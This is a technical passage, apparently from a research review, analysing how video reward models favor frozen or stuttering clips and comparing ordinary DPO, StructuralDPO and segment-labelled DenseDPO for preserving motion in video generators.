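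The published weights don't support the simplest version of this explanation, that VisionReward learned to penalize motion. If the model does favor low motion, that comes from the points for stability and intact shapes. Those weights reflect human votes, but the voters were comparing ordinary clips from three 2024 generators, in which an unstable picture usually meant an error. They may not have wanted clips in which nothing moves. VisionReward's score is a plain sum, so it can't give stability less weight when nothing moves.

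Averaging is also weaker protection than Wu and colleagues suggest. It keeps overall votes from determining how much each of VideoReward's three scores counts, but each score still comes from human votes on that criterion. Liu and colleagues instruct the model to rate visual quality "with a focus on static factors", and a good frame does just as well on those factors when it is repeated. The motion-quality votes were partly about stability, which a frozen video has. Only the score for matching the prompt clearly penalizes a frozen copy, and the prompts in this test described demanding actions.

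### The motion ladder

Li and colleagues ran a harder test on several reward models in November 2026. They made a "motion ladder" from each of 120 edited videos in VE-Bench, with four versions: the original, hold-2 and hold-4 copies with repeated frames, and a frozen copy of the first frame. They measured how often one of the three altered copies received the highest score, which they call the capture rate. They also compared the original with individual altered copies.

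One score combined three automatic measures: how well the edit follows the instruction, how well it preserves the source video, and how consistent it is over time. VideoScore, another model tested, was trained on human ratings of short generated clips. The last row of the table shows what random scoring would produce.

| Score | A copy ranks first | Original beats hold-2 | Original beats frozen |
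|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 97% | 6% | 1% |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% | 50% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% | 43% |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 98% | 11% | 7% |
| Random scoring | 75% | 50% | 50% |

A capture rate of 76% is close to chance because three of the four versions are altered copies. Random scoring of 120 ladders would usually give a rate between 67% and 83%, so VideoScore and VideoReward performed at about chance level. Their capture rates show that they fail to recognize the original, but are weak evidence of whether they favor stillness. VideoReward's 35% against hold-2 copies is too low to be chance, so it does favor copies with repeated frames on these videos.

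By contrast, the composite and the motion-quality score had capture rates far above chance. The composite's high rate comes mainly from its temporal-consistency part. When Li and colleagues tested two consistency measures separately, a copy scored best every time on both. Without the temporal part, the composite's capture rate fell to 62%, which is better than chance. The rate fell less on edits made with another program, UniVideo, from 100% to 83%. None of the composite's parts was trained on human comparisons, so its bias toward the copies cannot have come from raters.

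A general-purpose AI judge fell in between. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate the UniVideo versions from 1 to 7. It gave the frozen clip the lowest score for every video, and the frozen clips averaged 3.71, against 5.29 for the originals. But it did not penalize the stutter in the hold-2 and hold-4 copies, which averaged 5.38 and 5.29.

### Why VideoReward does well in one test and badly in the other

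Differences in test design partly explain why VideoReward's two results seem to contradict each other. Wu and colleagues compared each original video with one alternative, while a ladder compares it with three. If each of the three had an independent 20% chance of outscoring the original, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did. The ladder also includes mild alterations, which VideoReward handles worse than full freezing.

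The results for frozen copies must also depend on the videos or the prompts, because neither point alone explains them. In single comparisons, VideoReward scored the frozen copy higher in 57% of cases on VE-Bench but in at most 20% on Wu and colleagues' videos.

VideoReward's separate scores suggest how. Its overall score is the sum of the three, as *IsoVRBench* (2026) notes, so the change in visual quality follows from the changes in the other two and in the total. These are the average changes relative to the original edits:

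| Copy | Motion quality | Match with the prompt | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-2 | +0.32 | −0.32 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Frozen | +0.52 | −0.59 | +0.10 | +0.03 |

Freezing an edited video raises VideoReward's motion-quality score and lowers its text score, which measures match with the prompt, by almost the same amount. A small gain in visual quality then makes the frozen copy's average higher. The text score probably falls much more on Wu and colleagues' videos, because a frozen clip can still fulfill an instruction to change a person's clothes but not a prompt for a skateboard jump. If the motion-quality score rises on those videos too, VideoReward passed their test because of its text score, even though its motion score was wrong.

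The quality of the videos before freezing may also matter. VE-Bench uses older editing models, and if their edits flicker, freezing them removes a real fault. Breaking down VideoReward's scores on Wu and colleagues' frozen copies would show which explanation is better.

*IsoVRBench* tests reward models on pairs of clips in which one clip has been damaged in a known way. When the damage was held frames, where a frame is repeated so that motion stops, VideoReward preferred the undamaged clip in 71.6% of pairs. VisionReward bases its scores on yes-or-no answers, which can miss such damage altogether, and it gave both clips the same score in 21% of all the benchmark's pairs.

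These results also complicate Wu and colleagues' advice to train on separate scores. VideoReward scores motion quality separately, but that score did worse on the ladder than the overall score that includes it. Separate scores help only if each covers a single quality, because a score that covers both stability and clear movement can still reward a video for gaining one while losing the other.

### Motion that the network detects but doesn't use

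A reward model may miss a change between two clips because it represents them nearly identically, or because the difference in representation doesn't affect its final score. Li and colleagues checked which was happening with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values. They applied it to their own reward model, which had learned from about 7,700 edits, each rated by around six people. They trained the probe on all but one of the source videos, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every source video.

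The probe distinguished frozen copies from originals with 96.2% accuracy, but its accuracy for hold-2 and hold-4 copies was only 52.9% (95% confidence interval 47–59%), no better than guessing. The network therefore represented a complete freeze clearly, but this information had little effect on its score, which was higher for the original than for the frozen copy only 57% of the time.

Training the model further to prefer originals raised that figure to 73%, but it still picked the original over the hold-2 copy only 47% of the time. For mild changes, the information seems to be missing or hard to extract. Li and colleagues caution that another classifier or more training data might still recover it.

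Sparse frame sampling may be one reason. VisionReward's training videos, for example, had only 4 frames per second. If a model samples a 24-frame-per-second clip at that rate, each frame it receives from a hold-2 copy is at most a twenty-fourth of a second away from the matching frame of the original. The two sets of frames are almost identical, so the model receives almost none of the stutter that viewers dislike. Sparse sampling can't fully explain VideoReward's results, because its motion-quality score rose for hold-2 copies.

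### What the human votes imply about inheritance

Raters rejected the hold-2 and hold-4 copies almost unanimously, so a model that scores them above the originals isn't reproducing their judgment. In the 90 comparisons between an original and a copy with held frames or false motion, VideoReward's overall score matched the human majority 53% of the time, excluding ties. The figure was 46% for VideoScore, 32% for the composite, and 23% for VideoReward's motion-quality score.

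VideoReward may still have inherited the preference indirectly. The people who labeled its training pairs compared ordinary generated clips and may have favored steady ones because they had fewer errors. A network trained on those choices could learn to reward steadiness, even in copies that the same people would have rejected. The preference would then come from the labels, but the mistake would come from how the network applies it to unfamiliar clips.

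The votes also concern stutter, not slowness, and raters never judged the smoothly slowed clips. VideoReward gave those clips a higher motion-quality score than the originals in 89% of comparisons. That could be an error, or it could match what many raters would choose.

### Training a generator on these scores

A flaw in a reward model matters more once training exploits it. Li and colleagues tuned UniVideo and the generator CogVideoX-2B on various rewards, adjusting each model in whatever direction raised the score of its finished clips. The table shows how much the motion in the clips changed.

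| Reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical-flow reward | −35% | −88% |
| Li and colleagues' motion-aware reward | +1% | +9% |

The composite ranked a copy first on nearly every ladder, yet it increased the motion of CogVideoX-2B, so a bad ladder result does not guarantee that motion will fall. A score can rise in many ways, and which one training produces also depends on the generator. The samples are also small, with the CogVideoX-2B results coming from eight videos. The UniVideo figures cover only edits that started with real motion, and the reported significance test corresponds to six such videos. Across all the UniVideo edits, motion fell by 28% under the composite.

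Li and colleagues saw no comparable loss of motion when they used the reward model only to pick the highest-scoring of several UniVideo outputs. Ordinary outputs of one model seldom differ in motion as much as a clip and its frozen copy, so the reward model's preference for still clips had little effect on the choice. A flawed reward model should therefore do less harm when it labels DPO pairs than when it is a direct training target, although a slight bias in the labels can still accumulate over many rounds of training.

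Larger experiments by Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, show how much the choice of reward model can matter. They built UnifiedReward-Flex, a vision-language model that compares two clips and picks criteria to suit the prompt. For a fight scene, it may add a criterion for action and physics to its standard ones. They used it to tune the generator Wan2.1 with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, Wan2.1 made six clips, the reward model compared them in pairs, and training made the clips that won most often more likely. They also tuned Wan2.1 with two other reward models:

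| Wan2.1 version | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 58.6 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Tuned with VideoReward | 41.6 | 98.5 | 96.7 |
| Tuned with UnifiedReward-Think | 58.3 | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Tuned with UnifiedReward-Flex | 70.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 |

Training Wan2.1 with VideoReward lowered its dynamic degree by 17 points, even though VideoReward had rejected about four in five of Wu and colleagues' frozen copies. A reward model can reject a frozen clip and still favor the calmer of two moving clips, which is the comparison it makes throughout training. The 0.3-point drop with UnifiedReward-Think is negligible.

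UnifiedReward-Flex raised motion without lowering smoothness or consistency. It was built from UnifiedReward-Think, so a difference in the underlying network is unlikely to explain its 12.5-point lead. The flexible criteria may be responsible, but Wang and colleagues also trained the model on evaluations written by GPT-5.2 and then on human-labeled pairs. Either step could have led it to score movement higher. With the newer generator Wan2.2, which already had a dynamic degree of 80.0, the gain was only half a point.

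VideoReward doesn't always reduce motion. In *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (2026), training on preferences based on its overall score raised the dynamic degree of all four image-to-video models tested. Image-to-video models often produce too little movement before such training, so a clip that fails to carry out the requested action may lose more on the text score than it gains for stability.

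The training target also matters. In *CoRe*, which updates the reward model along with the generator, dynamic degree fell from 68.1 to 56.9 when training pushed every clip toward a fixed score of 0.9, a drop equal to about eight of the 72 test videos. The reward model scored both real and generated clips at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and was always under pressure to raise its score. Setting the target relative to a matching real video removed that pressure in the 44% of training steps where the generated clip already scored as high as the real one. This makes the generator less likely to exploit a reward that barely distinguishes good clips from bad ones.

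Rewards designed for single images are an extreme case because they cannot detect movement. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes how they can push a generator toward static output. In *Reward-Forcing* (2026), applying such a reward to randomly chosen frames lowered the motion score by more than ten points.

### A reward model that receives motion as an input

Li and colleagues' remedy is to give the reward model the movement directly. Besides the source and edited videos, their motion-aware model receives the difference between each frame $x_t$ of the edit and the next:

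$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1} - x_t)$$

The tanh function leaves small differences almost unchanged and limits large ones, so a few big changes don't dominate. All the differences are zero in a frozen clip, and alternate ones are zero in a hold-2 copy. The stutter, which was nearly invisible in the network's internal values, therefore becomes a clear pattern in its input, without an optical-flow network.

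The model then trains on pairs in which the original edit always wins. In some, the loser is a hold-2, hold-4 or frozen copy. These pairs alone could teach the model that more motion is always better, so in other pairs the loser has a lot of false motion. The group created this motion by shifting each frame at random by up to 6 pixels in each direction and rotating it by up to 2 degrees.

The last part of the training is an anchor that keeps the new scores on ordinary edits correlated with those of the earlier reward model, which had learned from human ratings. Without it, the model could become good at detecting motion but lose its ability to judge other aspects of video quality.

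Li and colleagues removed one component at a time to see what each contributed:

| Version | Prefers the original to hold-2 | Rejects false motion | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without false-motion pairs | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The middle columns cover only 30 videos, from an editing model not used in training, so 53% means 16 of 30. The pattern is still clear. Without the frame differences, the model could no longer detect mild suppression, even though it had trained on thousands of the right kind of judgments in its earlier form and on the altered copies themselves. Without false-motion pairs, it detected motion but couldn't tell sensible movement from jitter.

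The group also tried a simpler fix, adding a term to the earlier reward model's score that measures how closely an edit's movement follows the source. This lowered the capture rate from 51% to 31%, while the complete motion-aware model lowered it to 0% on VE-Bench.

The model preferred the original to the smoothly slowed clip in 95% of cases, although it had not trained on such clips and they contain no long runs of identical frames. This suggests that it did not merely learn to spot repeated frames, which are easy to find in the differences but rare in real generator output. It also doesn't seem to reward motion for its own sake, since its scores on unaltered edits had a correlation of −0.10 with the amount of motion, which is compatible with zero.

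The reward model's agreement with people is weaker than its ladder results. It matched the human majority in 90% of comparisons with hold-2 copies, 93% with hold-4 copies, and 77% with clips whose motion came from another video. It almost always scores the original higher than a slowed clip, but there are no human votes on those comparisons. In text-to-video generation, a reward model trained to always prefer the faster version could penalize a clip that the user asked to be slow.

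## Comparing clips with matched motion

The corrections described so far change how a clip is scored or how much it counts in training. The first part of DenseDPO, which Wu and colleagues call StructuralDPO, changes the clips that raters see. The two clips in each pair move in nearly the same way (a motion-matched pair), so raters have to decide on other grounds.

### Two clips from one real video

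StructuralDPO starts from a real video $x$ and its caption, which serves as the prompt. It adds two unrelated noises, $\epsilon^0$ and $\epsilon^1$, to two copies of the video:

$$x_n^0 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^0, \qquad x_n^1 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^1$$

Both copies get the same share of noise, $\eta$. The generator then denoises each mixture into a finished clip. It makes an ordinary clip in $N$ steps, counted down from $N$ to 1. These mixtures already contain some video, so the generator starts at step $n = \text{round}(\eta N)$.

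With $N = 40$ and $\eta = 0.75$, generation starts at step 30 from a mixture of one quarter video and three quarters noise. Skipping ten of the 40 steps reduces computing time by about a quarter. Raters compare the two generated clips with each other, not with the real video.

Wu and colleagues used the same 30,000 prompts as for ordinary DPO and had raters label the new pairs in the same way. Again, about 10,000 pairs remained after they removed ties, so the two methods had similar amounts of training data.

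### Why the movement survives the noise

Noise hides small details before it hides large shapes. Suppose the values in the video and in the noise vary by about the same amount. At $\eta = 0.75$, the noise in any single value is three times as strong as the picture, which makes a finger unrecognizable. But the noise differs randomly from value to value, so averaging it over 100 values from a dancer's torso shrinks it to a tenth. The torso's contribution stays the same and is now about three times as strong as the noise. The generator can therefore still recover the torso's position in each frame, and so the dancer's movement, but it has to fill in the fingers, which come out differently for each noise sample.

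In ordinary generation, the early steps start from almost pure noise and settle these large shapes first. Chefer, Singer and colleagues (*VideoJAM*, 2025) found that the first 60 of 100 denoising steps determine a clip's coarse motion. When they noised 35,000 training videos to the levels of those steps, shuffling the frames made almost no difference to the generator's error. Ordinary training therefore seems to teach a generator little about the order of events at the steps that set the motion. A real video supplies some of what the generator is worst at, which may be why fast clips come out cleaner with this help.

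Starting with a quarter of real video skips only about the first 25 of those 100 steps, so some of the coarse motion may not yet be fixed. Wu and colleagues show example frames in which the movement stays the same at $\eta = 0.75$, but they don't report how much paired clips still differ in optical flow.

The match doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the earlier model of a rater who likes motion but minds artifacts more, the slower of two clips won 56% of the time when their motion differed by 0.6, so the winners moved 0.072 less than the losers on average. If matching reduces the difference to 0.06, the slower clip wins 50.6% of the time and the winners move only 0.0007 less on average. Making the difference in motion ten times smaller thus weakens the pressure toward low motion about a hundredfold, because the slower clip wins less often and each win involves a smaller difference.

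For each prompt, Wu and colleagues drew $\eta$ at random between 0.65 and 0.8, so the generator started between steps 26 and 32, and the real video made up 35% to 20% of the mixture. They chose this range to keep the motion of the two clips similar, which explains the upper limit. The lower limit probably keeps the clips from being so close to the real video, and so free of errors, that raters have nothing to compare.

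### Motion kept, some quality lost

The table compares the generator before training, after ordinary DPO and after StructuralDPO. The scores come from VisionReward, except for dynamic degree, which comes from VBench.

| Measure | Test prompts | Before | Ordinary DPO | StructuralDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | VideoJAM-bench | 84.16 | 80.25 | 84.69 |
| Dynamic degree | MotionBench | 83.69 | 72.55 | 79.95 |
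| Dynamic score | VideoJAM-bench | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.652 |
| Dynamic score | MotionBench | 0.840 | 0.709 | 0.839 |
| Visual quality | VideoJAM-bench | 0.192 | 0.371 | 0.341 |
| Visual quality | MotionBench | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.152 |
| Match with the prompt | VideoJAM-bench | 0.770 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Match with the prompt | MotionBench | 0.261 | 0.355 | 0.347 |

StructuralDPO's lead over ordinary DPO in dynamic degree is about 28 of 640 clips on VideoJAM-bench, a borderline difference. On MotionBench it is about 155 of 2,095, which is far too large to be chance. A third of the loss in dynamic degree remained on MotionBench, although the dynamic score recovered completely. On VideoJAM-bench, dynamic degree recovered, but the dynamic score stayed slightly below its starting value. Matching therefore prevented most, but perhaps not all, of the loss of motion.

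StructuralDPO achieved between two thirds and nine tenths of ordinary DPO's gains in visual quality and match with the prompt. People who compared the two generators' clips on the VideoJAM-bench prompts preferred StructuralDPO for dynamic degree, but ordinary DPO for text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency. In StructuralDPO's clip of the popping dancer, the dancer kept dancing, but the frames were oversaturated.

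More movement could account for some of the lost quality, since a clip with more motion has more chances to go wrong. But this effect can't be large, because labeling such pairs second by second later recovered the quality without losing the motion.

Wu and colleagues blame the similarity of the clips, partly because it reduces the variety of the training data. Both clips take their layout and action from the same real video, so raters will rarely find that only one follows the prompt. This may be why the match with the prompt improved less.

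### How the losing clip can spoil what both got right

Wu and colleagues' other explanation is that training on similar clips can make a generator unlearn things it already does well. Let $\Delta^w$ be the model's prediction error on the winner and $\Delta^l$ its error on the loser. The gradient of the DPO loss is then

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = C\,\nabla(\Delta^w - \Delta^l), \qquad C > 0$$

Training moves against this gradient, so it lowers the error on the winner and raises the error on the loser. The factor $C$ affects the size of the change, but not its direction.

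A wall behind the dancer may look the same in both clips and in the real video. The pull toward the winner's wall and the push away from the loser's cancel only if the model predicts the wall equally well in both clips. Otherwise, the clip with the larger error has the stronger effect, because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error. For example, if the prediction for one value in the wall is 0.10 too high in the winner and 0.12 too high in the loser, the gradients with respect to the prediction are twice those errors, 0.20 and 0.24. The push is then stronger than the pull by 0.04. Because the network handles the two nearly identical walls in much the same way, it gets worse at predicting a wall that was correct.

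The error on the wall could be larger in the losing clip because the network processes the whole clip at once, and a melted arm in one place can disturb its predictions elsewhere. The network was also tuned earlier on good videos, so it probably fits clean clips better than flawed ones. Many programs worsen the problem by adding the same noise to both clips during training, because the loser can then dominate at every training step, not just on average.

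Wu and colleagues used Flux-dev, an open image generator, to test whether an error in one place affects predictions elsewhere. They encoded 5,195 real images and blurred the central 6.25% of each encoded image at four strengths. They treated the intact image as the winner and the blurred one as the loser, added the same noise to both, and compared Flux's errors outside the patch, where the inputs were identical. The errors were larger for the blurred image, and the difference grew as the blur got stronger.

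Only the blurred patch could have caused this difference, so the test supports the assumption that a flaw disturbs predictions elsewhere. But the group didn't train Flux on these pairs, so it didn't test whether the disturbance leads to unlearning. DPO might only make the network worse at predicting walls next to melted arms, which would do little harm to clean clips.

*Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (July 2026) comes closer to testing the consequence. Its method, cIPO, uses a real video as the winner and a copy that the generator has noised and restored as the loser. The paper derives a condition for when training makes the winner less likely. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the winner and the loser, one small DPO update changes the winner's log-likelihood in proportion to

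$$\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

With the wall's values of 0.20 and 0.24, this gives 0.04 − 0.048 = −0.008, so the winner becomes less likely. The same thing happened in the later stages of training, when the model's error on the winners rose clearly above that of the frozen reference model. Adding a penalty that applies only when the model does worse than the reference on a winner kept the error near or below the reference level.

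Another remedy is to weaken the push away from the loser. Xu, Kai and colleagues (*Beyond Reward Margin*, 2025) also found that the push can harm the winner when the model barely distinguishes the two clips. They multiply the loser's term by a weight between 0 and 1, which is one half when both clips have the same implicit reward. In the example, this would reduce the push from 0.24 to 0.12, which is less than the pull of 0.20, so the wall would improve.

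A training loss can also ignore the parts that the clips share. In *Mind the Generative Details*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced LocalDPO, which uses real videos as winners and makes the losers by having the generator redraw randomly shaped regions of the same videos. For CogVideoX-2B, training with losses calculated over whole clips lowered imaging quality slightly, from 65.9 to about 65.2. Adding a DPO loss restricted to the redrawn regions raised it to 70.8. The shared parts of a matched pair may therefore do harm or at least dilute the signal, but the gain could also come from the extra weight that the added loss gave the redrawn regions.

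None of these experiments shows how much of StructuralDPO's lost quality came from unlearning and how much from the lack of variety. Training StructuralDPO again with a penalty like cIPO's would help separate the two.

### When one clip gets more help than the other

Both clips in a StructuralDPO pair start with the same share of noise. In the failed trial described earlier, Wu and colleagues gave each clip a different $\eta$. If this had worked, a developer could have labeled the pairs with almost no effort by picking the clip with more guidance as the winner.

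Suppose the winner starts at $\eta = 0.65$ and the loser at 0.8. With 40 steps, the generator processes the winner for 26 steps and the loser for 32. Any slight change in texture from the extra six steps would appear throughout every loser, while a deformed hand appears in only some pairs, often for a few frames. A network could predict nearly all the labels from the texture without learning anything about hands. Using equal noise for both clips removes this texture cue, just as matching their motion removes the movement cue. Wu and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

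Other groups deliberately treat the two clips in a pair unequally. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) corrupts selected regions of driving videos at two strengths and takes the less corrupted version as the winner. The treatment is even less equal in LocalDPO and cIPO, where the winners are real videos that the generator never altered. By Wu and colleagues' reasoning, their generators could also have learned to recognize traces of processing instead of visible faults.

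Removing such traces probably doesn't fully explain cIPO's results. It could account for the gains on automatic detectors of synthetic images, but people also chose cIPO's clips over those of three other versions, including ordinary DPO, in 59% to 72% of cases, depending on the criterion. Unequal pairs can evidently work, and it would be worth finding out why they failed in Wu and colleagues' version.

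Wu and colleagues propose a similar way to get labels without annotators, for training a generator to follow prompts. They would generate one clip from the original prompt and another from a slightly altered version, and the first would usually match the original prompt better. I would check this for shortcuts too, because the preferred and rejected clips would again differ in how they were made.

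### Other ways to match clips

Wu and colleagues suggest that an image-to-video generator could make both clips from one starting image. The clips would share a subject and setting but could differ more than two versions of the same real video do, which might restore some of the lost variety. The starting image could also come from an image generator, so the prompt could describe something nobody has filmed, such as a dragon. But one clip could show the dragon flying and the other sitting still, so annotators would again be choosing between a livelier clip and a calmer one.

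*VideoGPA* (2026) comes close to comparing clips with matched motion. For each starting image, it generates several clips from a prompt that specifies the camera's movements in order, then pairs them by how consistent the scene's geometry is. A motionless clip has an unfair advantage on such a test, and *VideoGPA* discards pairs with static motion, leaving about 2,500 pairs for each model. An automatic measure picks the winners, so the method doesn't show how human raters would choose between clips made from the same image.

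Several groups pair a generated clip with real footage instead. *RealDPO* (2025) uses real videos as winners and the model's ordinary samples as losers, without matching their motion. *Reg-DPO* (2025) generates the loser from an image taken from the real video, so the two clips at least share a scene. It adopted real footage after finding that only 10.9% of its pairs of generated clips had both a clear difference and a good winner.

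*Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* compared four kinds of losing video, each paired with a real video as the winner. In the table, authenticity is the score from a synthetic-video detector.

| How the loser was made | Authenticity | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 0.830 | 0.973 | 0.919 |
| From the same first frame | 0.829 | 0.974 | 0.926 |
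| With guidance from the real video | 0.822 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| By noising and restoring the real video | 0.862 | 0.979 | 0.925 |

Sharing the first frame made little difference, apart from a small gain in subject consistency. Noised and restored copies did best on two of the three measures, but they took 4 seconds to make, compared with 15 for the others. Every method had the same total computing time, so their speed may have allowed more training. The comparison also leaves out dynamic degree, and a still clip does well on smoothness and consistency, so the table can't show which method best preserves motion.

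Huang and colleagues' results with LocalDPO give stronger support for matching. Training CogVideoX-2B on real videos paired with unrelated generated clips left its imaging quality at 65.8, no better than before training, while training it on real videos paired with partly redrawn copies raised the score to 70.8. But only the redrawn copies allowed the loss to focus on particular regions, so the better result can't be credited to matching alone.

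### What matched pairs cannot teach

Labels on pairs with matched motion can't pass on a low-motion preference, but they also can't teach the generator to produce more motion. StructuralDPO's dynamic degree on VideoJAM-bench was practically the same as before training. A generator whose dancers barely move would probably learn to draw their hands better, but not to make them move more.

Matched pairs also provide little training signal for the early denoising steps, because the two clips look almost the same once training adds enough noise to hide the details. Both clips take their coarse motion from the real video, so raters rarely get the chance to reject errors such as a skateboarder who never leaves the ground. The finished generator can still make these errors, because it starts from pure noise and has to produce the coarse motion itself.

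Pairs whose winner is a real video could in principle teach a generator to produce more movement. If the generator's copy of a jump is lower than the original, the winner moves more than the loser, and DPO trains the generator toward the higher jump. No rater votes on these pairs, so a low-motion preference can't reverse the label. Whether LocalDPO or cIPO has this effect is unknown, because neither group measured dynamic degree. Huang and colleagues report VideoReward's motion-quality score, which fell for CogVideoX-2B and rose for CogVideoX-5B, but that score can also rise when a clip is frozen.

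## Labeling short segments instead of whole clips

Because both clips in a matched pair follow the same real video, they also line up in time. If the skateboarder in the real video takes off after two seconds, so does the skateboarder in each generated copy, and a rater can compare the two take-offs. In an independent pair, one skateboarder may be in the air while the other is still rolling. The second part of DenseDPO relies on this alignment to have raters label each second of a matched pair (a segment-level label) instead of giving one verdict on all five seconds.

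A single preference label often describes a pair of clips poorly. If one clip has better hands in the first two seconds but a melting leg in the fourth, the rater must either call a tie, which removes the pair from training, or pick a winner, which gives good and bad seconds the same label.

### The loss for segments

Wu and colleagues divide both clips into $F$ segments. The label $l_f$ is +1 if the first clip is better in segment $f$, −1 if the second clip is better, and 0 for a tie. Let $d_f$ be the first clip's implicit reward in that segment minus the second clip's. The implicit reward is an error, so a negative $d_f$ means that training has so far favored the first clip there. The loss is

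$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta \sum_{f=1}^{F} l_f\, d_f\Big)\right]$$

With a single segment, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Here is a five-second pair with invented values, in which the first clip has the melting leg in its fourth second:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label $l_f$ | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference $d_f$ | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0 |
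| Product $l_f d_f$ | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0 |

The products add up to −0.004. With $\beta = 500$, the value inside the sigmoid is 2, and the loss is about 0.13. The loss is low because the model already matches the rater's choice on every second that has a winner.

If the rater had instead given a single label of +1, because the first clip won two seconds and lost one, the loss would use the plain sum of the differences, 0.0005. It would come to about 0.83, which is worse than the 0.69 of an untrained model. Training can lower this loss by making the model better at any part of the first clip, including the melting leg, and worse at any part of the second, including the intact leg.

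The printed formula adds up the segments before applying the sigmoid, but the pseudocode in the same paper applies the sigmoid to each frame separately, drops the ties and averages the resulting losses. It also halves $\beta$. For the example, this gives a loss of about 0.54. The two losses are on different scales, so it is more useful to compare how they divide the training effort. The printed formula can let success on one segment hide a mistake on another, which the pseudocode avoids. Suppose two segments contribute 4 and −1 to the value inside the sigmoid, so the model is right about the first and wrong about the second. The formula adds them to get 3 and scales the gradient for both by $1-\sigma(3)$, about 0.05. When the sigmoid is applied separately, the factors are 0.02 for the first segment and 0.73 for the second.

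The results probably come from the per-frame version, because the training description also includes averaging over everything that isn't a tie. A group that implements the formula instead may test a somewhat different method. The pseudocode also pools the frames of a whole batch, so a pair with five decided seconds counts five times as much as a pair with one.

In both versions, the labels determine only which errors count toward the loss. The melting leg can still disturb the network's predictions for the first second, so some of the unlearning described for matched pairs may remain.

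### Three times the work per pair

The group labeled segments in 10,000 of the 30,000 matched pairs made for StructuralDPO. Labeling every second of these pairs took about as long as making 30,000 whole-clip judgments. DenseDPO therefore needs a third of the videos, as stated in the abstract, but about as much human labor.

More than 80% of the pairs had at least one second with a clear winner, while only about a third of the whole-clip comparisons had produced one. The same labeling time yielded a little over 8,000 usable pairs, compared with about 10,000 from whole-clip labeling, but each pair had up to five labels.

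In over 60% of the pairs, or roughly three quarters of the usable ones, each clip won at least one second. For these pairs, a single label for the whole clip would be wrong about part of it. Some of the disagreement between seconds may be noise, since a rater makes five judgments and could get any of them wrong.

### Motion and quality together

The table compares the three ways of training on human labels. Dynamic degree and imaging quality come from VBench, the other scores from VisionReward.

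| Measure | Test prompts | Ordinary DPO | StructuralDPO | DenseDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | VideoJAM-bench | 80.25 | 84.69 | 85.38 |
| Dynamic degree | MotionBench | 72.55 | 79.95 | 84.73 |
| Imaging quality | VideoJAM-bench | 60.38 | 59.78 | 60.92 |
| Imaging quality | MotionBench | 61.20 | 59.84 | 61.52 |
| Visual quality | VideoJAM-bench | 0.371 | 0.341 | 0.376 |
| Visual quality | MotionBench | 0.172 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
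| Match with the prompt | VideoJAM-bench | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| Match with the prompt | MotionBench | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Temporal consistency | VideoJAM-bench | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.632 |
| Temporal consistency | MotionBench | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.232 |

DenseDPO produces videos of about the same quality as ordinary DPO, without the loss of motion. Its dynamic degree is about a point higher than the untuned generator's on both sets of prompts, but a difference that small could be chance.

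People who compared clips for all 128 VideoJAM-bench prompts mostly agreed with these scores. They preferred DenseDPO to StructuralDPO and to the untuned generator on text alignment, visual quality, temporal consistency and dynamic degree. DenseDPO and ordinary DPO differed clearly only on dynamic degree.

On MotionBench, DenseDPO scores 12.2 points higher than ordinary DPO on dynamic degree. Matching alone accounts for 7.4 of those points, and the segment labels add the other 4.8, or about 100 of 2,095 clips, which is probably more than chance. On VideoJAM-bench, matching adds 4.4 points and the segment labels only 0.7, or about four of 640 clips. Matching alone lowers quality somewhat, and adding the segment labels restores it.

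It isn't clear why segment labels would preserve motion, since matching has already removed most of the difference in movement. Perhaps a whole-clip label pushes the generator away from the losing clip's good seconds, some of which show fast movement done well. Segment labels leave those seconds out as ties or count them as wins.

### Better labels or finer labels

People may simply judge one second more carefully than five. To check this, Wu and colleagues merged each pair's segment labels into one by majority vote and trained StructuralDPO on the result. They also varied the number of labels and, besides the 40% reversal described earlier, tried reversing 20%. These are the results on VideoJAM-bench:

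| Labels used in training | Visual quality | Match with the prompt | Temporal consistency | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-clip labels (StructuralDPO) | 0.341 | 0.843 | 0.602 | 84.69 |
| Segment labels merged by majority | 0.342 | 0.847 | 0.608 | 84.54 |
| Segment labels, 40% reversed | 0.250 | 0.782 | 0.556 | 84.27 |
| Half the segment labels | 0.305 | 0.806 | 0.589 | 84.25 |
| Segment labels, 20% reversed | 0.368 | 0.846 | 0.602 | 84.85 |
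| All segment labels (DenseDPO) | 0.376 | 0.863 | 0.632 | 85.38 |
| Twice as many segment labels | 0.395 | 0.882 | 0.654 | 85.55 |

Merging the labels removed nearly all of the gain. The same people's judgments of the same seconds therefore help only if training links each judgment to the second it describes. This is the best evidence that the finer labels themselves improve quality.

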